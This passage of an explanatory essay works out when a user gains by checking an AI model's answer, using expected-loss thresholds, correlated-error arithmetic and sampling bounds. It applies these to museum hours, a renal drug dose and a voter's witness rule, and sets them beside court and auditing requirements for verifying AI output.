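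The rule compares checking with acting unchecked, but a user can also decline to act. Doctors face a similar three-way choice. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds for the probability of disease, which Pauker and Kassirer worked out for an imperfect test. The doctor rules out disease without testing below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the upper one, so the test helps only between them. Similarly, when an AI answer is very likely wrong, the user is better off looking the matter up from scratch.

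### A museum's opening hours

Suppose an assistant says that a museum ten minutes' walk away is open until six. If the answer is wrong, the user wastes 20 minutes walking there and back, so L is 20.

The nearest measurement of q comes from a test by the firm Searchable, which asked AI assistants more than 72,000 questions about British high-street shops. According to Search Engine Journal, one answer in 16 was wrong, which gives an estimate of 6.25% for q.

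Asking a second assistant takes a minute. In the earlier example of two assistants with correlated errors, the second gave a different answer 69% of the time when the first was wrong (d = 0.69) and 12% of the time when the first was right (f = 0.12). A false alarm would send the user to the museum's website, which takes a minute and a half, so r is 1.5.

The second query isn't worth making, because it is expected to save 0.0625 × 0.69 × 20 = 0.86 minutes and take 1 + 0.9375 × 0.12 × 1.5 = 1.17 minutes.

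Going straight to the website is a grounded check. If it catches 95% of errors and raises no false alarms, it saves 1.19 minutes on average but takes 1.5, so it isn't worth making either, and she should walk over without checking.

The answer changes if the museum is an hour's drive away. L is then 120 minutes, and checking the website takes 1.5 minutes but saves 7.1 on average. With these figures, the website is worth checking once a wasted trip would take more than about 25 minutes, and asking the second assistant is not the best choice for any length of trip.

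L should include losses to other people. PPC Land (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Google AI summary falsely stated that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close permanently at the end of the month, and its owner spent days correcting the record. A searcher who believed the summary missed at most a meal there, but anyone who passed the news on could have driven customers away from the bakery.

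### A drug dose

Suppose a woman caring for her father asks an assistant whether his usual dose of a medicine is still safe now that his kidneys are failing. Suppose also that a serious overdose would cost $100,000, a second query $1 of her time, and a call to a pharmacist $20.

We can take q as 5%, which is plausible for general questions about medicines because *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found mean accuracies of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on questions about 20 cancer drugs. It may be too low for her father. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) scored 1,600 answers about 100 elderly patients and found that quality tended to fall as kidney function declined. Those answers date from October 2024, and their scores can't be converted into an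 error rate because they also covered references and disclaimers.

Asking the second assistant is well worth the cost. It saves $3,450 on average (0.05 × 0.69 × $100,000) and costs $1 plus about $2 for false alarms.

But its agreement doesn't make the dose safe to give, because there is still a 1.8% chance that the dose is wrong. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio of a pass, (1 − f) ÷ (1 − d). *Odds Law* (2026) calls this rule the verification odds law. Here the ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.31, or about 2.8, which raises the odds from 19:1 to 54:1.

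Suppose the pharmacist catches 95% of errors, raises a false alarm 1% of the time, and makes mistakes unrelated to the assistants'.

| The answer has passed | Chance it is still wrong | Expected loss from acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | $5,000 |
| A second assistant | 1.8% | $1,820 |
| A pharmacist | 0.27% | $265 |
| Both | 0.09% | $94 |

After the second assistant agrees, a $20 call still prevents an expected loss of more than $1,700. So asking a second assistant is a weak check, worth making in addition to the call but not instead of it. More accurate assistants would not change this conclusion much. If each were wrong 5% of the time and their errors were as strongly correlated as before, an answer they agreed on would still have about a 1.4% chance of being wrong.

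Asking the same assistant again would probably add even less. Barbonus and colleagues repeated their prompts eight days later and found no significant difference in the overall scores.

The 95% catch rate for the pharmacist is optimistic. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites studies in which a second person caught up to 95% of medication errors, enough to cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But in a 2018 simulation it also lists, nurses' double checks caught every wrong vial but only 33% of dosing errors. If the pharmacist caught only 33%, the chance of a wrong dose after both checks would be 1.2%, not 0.09%.

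Evidence from real wards is weaker still. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite an earlier review that found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer medication errors than one. They note that hospitals often record that a second check took place, but not whether it was independent. The daughter can make her check more independent by giving the pharmacist her father's details and asking for the right dose before mentioning the assistant's answer.

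### Finding the error rate without checking everything

Published tests give a starting value for q, but it has to be a rate per answer. Searchable also tested assistants on 165 London businesses, asking about 81 questions per business, and found at least one basic fact wrong or missing for 93% of the businesses. Even if only 3% of answers were faulty, and the faults fell at random, about 92% of businesses would have at least one.

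A user's own record can be a better guide, as long as she builds it by checking answers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes that people learn the truth about an AI only when they verify an answer, and that unverified use leaves a noisier, over-optimistic impression. This is reasonable, because many wrong answers never cause visible trouble. A check therefore improves the user's estimate of q as well as testing the answer.

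A user can estimate how often an assistant gets a certain kind of question wrong without checking every answer. She could roll a die after each answer of that kind and look the answer up whenever she rolls a six. The selection has to be random, because she will overestimate the error rate if she checks only answers that look suspicious, and will probably underestimate it if she checks only those that are easy to look up. She should also check answers against a reliable source, because a second assistant may miss the errors she is trying to count.

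If n random checks find no error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the error rate is q, the chance that all n answers are right is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 checks with no errors and about 1% after 300.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who were reporting no complications from new keyhole operations. A surgeon who had done 30 operations without a complication might still have a complication rate of nearly 10%. The paper credits the formula to Hanley and gives it for samples of more than 30. One error in 300 checks would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

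With the earlier figures, the museum's website isn't worth opening if q is below 7.9%, which 38 clean checks would establish. Skipping the pharmacist would require q to be below about 0.02%, which would take more than 14,000 clean checks to establish. A personal record can therefore justify relying on unchecked answers about opening hours, but hardly anyone could build one long enough for drug doses.

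Checking a fixed share of answers can be unreliable when there are few answers. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) sensibly tells students to check every reference that a model generates from memory. For facts that a tool extracts directly from a paper, it calls a 25% sample sufficient for most purposes. That is plenty for 1,200 facts, because students would check 300. With 12 facts they would check only three, and even if six of the 12 were wrong, a random sample of three would include no errors 9% of the time.

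The limit applies only to the kind of question sampled. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested three assistants on drug questions. ChatGPT answered every question about general product information correctly, but all three did poorly on medicines for children. A parent who had sampled only ChatGPT's answers to the general questions would have had no warning of this, though each category had only about four questions.

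The limit also stops applying when the model changes, because the sample came from the old model. Barbonus and colleagues checked that none of the companies had made a relevant update while the team was collecting answers. Ordinary users rarely check this, and may not notice when an assistant switches to a different model. An older record still gives some idea of what to expect, but the count of clean checks should start again. It should also restart if the facts may have changed, such as when a new tax year begins.

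### What to check first

An answer about a dose might explain how the drug works, who developed it, how much to take and what not to combine it with. The daughter should first check the claims her decision depends on, which here are the amount and the combinations. If she would do the same thing even if a claim were false, checking it can wait.

Claim-by-claim checking can't find what an answer leaves out, and omissions made up more than half of the failures in the test of financial advice. Sometimes the question itself leaves out a detail that matters. Barbonus and colleagues gave the assistants each patient's kidney function and list of medicines, but acknowledge that the right dose may also depend on body weight or dialysis. The daughter can ask a pharmacist what else could affect the dose.

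For the claims that matter, a sensible order takes cheap and independent checks first:

1. Redo any arithmetic on a calculator. It takes seconds, and the calculator shares none of the model's mistakes.
2. Open the cited page and search for the sentence that supports the claim. If the answer has no link, go to the official page.
3. If no good page turns up within a minute or two, ask the question in a new chat, then ask a comparably good model from another developer. Disagreement is a reason to go on. Agreement is enough only if the remaining risk is small compared with the cost of the next check.
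4. Search for a reason the answer might be wrong, such as a recent change in the rule.
5. Ask someone who knows the case or will apply the rule, such as the pharmacist or the election office. This is usually the slowest check, so it comes last for small matters. When a mistake would be grave, it should come first.

*The Decision to Verify* seems to count against putting web pages ahead of other assistants. People in the study who consulted additional AI sources gave more accurate answers, while those who searched the web did not. The participants chose their own checks, so the people who consulted more assistants may have differed in other ways. Still, a search helps only if the person finds the right page and reads the relevant part, and someone who is bad at that may do better with step 3.

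People with many answers also have to choose which ones to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows that starting where assistants disagree can be a mistake. The paper models nine AI workers voting on yes-or-no questions. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they all rely on the same bad evidence. A better checker reviews about a quarter of the cases.

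When bad evidence misleads each worker 80% of the time, checking the closest votes first leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for checking cases at random. When it misleads them 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Checking the unanimous votes first then leaves 6.7% of all verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checking and 10.0% for checking close votes first. These results come from a calculation with invented figures, not a test of real assistants, but they give a reason to check some unanimous answers too, especially on subjects where the rules have recently changed.

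### What courts and auditors require

Courts leave lawyers little room to decide whether checking is worth the effort. The 10th Circuit, a US federal appeals court, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to verify every citation, legal authority and piece of evidence that generative AI produces, and that those who don't may lose their case as a result. The Florida Supreme Court has also issued a rule on AI hallucinations in filings, according to *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026).

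In New York, a lawyer's signature on a filing already certifies that he made a reasonable inquiry. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes a foreclosure appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which one side's lawyer cited at least 23 invented cases across five filings. He suggested that most of his citations were accurate, which the court found incompatible with his duty of candour. It fined him $5,000 for the fabrications and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. Rovini advises lawyers to pull the original source for every case they cite.

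The decision rule helps explain why courts insist that lawyers check every citation. A lookup costs little, and much of the harm from a false citation falls on the opponent, the judge and the client. Fines shift some of that loss to the lawyer. If a lookup costs $50 of a lawyer's time and a fabricated citation costs him $5,000, he should check any citation with more than about a 1% chance of being invented, even if he cares only about his own money.

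Legal ethics rules are more flexible about work that doesn't go before a judge. Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* reprints the American Bar Association's formal opinion of July 2024, which says that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts needn't reread them all if he has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't give a sample size. If he tested ten contracts and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 26%, using the exact calculation because ten is too few for the 3/n shortcut.

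Auditors' problem is closer to an AI user's, because they have to judge thousands of claims by a company that knows more than they do. The PCAOB is the US board that oversees auditors of public companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, lets them test every item, pick out particular items or draw a sample. Testing everything may be appropriate when there are only a few large items, when the risk is high and nothing else gives enough evidence, or when a computer can do it. Auditors may pick out items that look suspicious or have a history of error, but they can't assume the results hold for the rest.

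The standard also ranks evidence in much the same order as the checks above. Knowledgeable outside sources are generally more reliable than the company's own, evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than indirect evidence, and original documents are better than copies. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself. More of the same type of evidence "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence", and the same applies to asking a fifth assistant trained on the same web pages.

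### Can anyone really estimate these numbers?

Hardly anyone knows q or L for their question, and people rarely do this kind of calculation even when trained to. *The threshold model revisited* reports that few clinicians use the medical version at the bedside, although charts that make it easier have existed for decades. Doctors probably act on different thresholds, which may explain some of the wide variation in how they treat similar patients.

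But people can often compare a check with a mistake without putting a number on either. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* starts from the observation that doctors already weigh harms intuitively. They may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very likely, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A user can ask how many needless checks she would make to avoid one such mistake. If she would make 20 to avoid a wasted walk, she should check when q is above about 5%. If she would make 10,000 to avoid poisoning her father, the threshold is about 0.01%, so she should check almost any answer about his medicine.

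Rough estimates are usually good enough. Suppose q for the drug dose were 0.5% instead of 5%, and L were $10,000 instead of $100,000. The expected loss would be a hundred times smaller, but the $20 call to the pharmacist would still save about $47. Estimates matter most when checking and not checking are almost equally good, but then a wrong choice does little harm. Google's AI summaries are correct and reputably sourced nine times out of ten, according to Popular Science's *Study*. If q for the museum were 10%, opening the website would be worthwhile, saving 24 seconds on average.

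The objection is much stronger when the user doesn't know that her question is unusual. The Minnesota voter might take q from the June voting test, in which about 12% of answers in English were outdated or false. She can't tell that outdated answers are common for her question, because she doesn't know that the law recently changed.

L can be just as hard to judge, because it depends on how the answer is wrong. The old witness rule is stricter than the new one, so if the voter follows it and finds a registered voter to sign, her ballot is still valid and the mistake does no harm. If she can only ask people who aren't registered, she could lose her vote. And if the assistant had instead named someone who isn't allowed to witness a ballot, officials might reject hers.

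She can't tell in advance which kind of mistake she faces, so she should plan for the worse one. If she would queue for an hour to vote, a rejected ballot is at least as bad for her as losing 60 minutes. With q at 12% and a 95% chance that the election office would correct a wrong answer, calling is worth at least 6.8 minutes to her on average, so she should call if it takes five.
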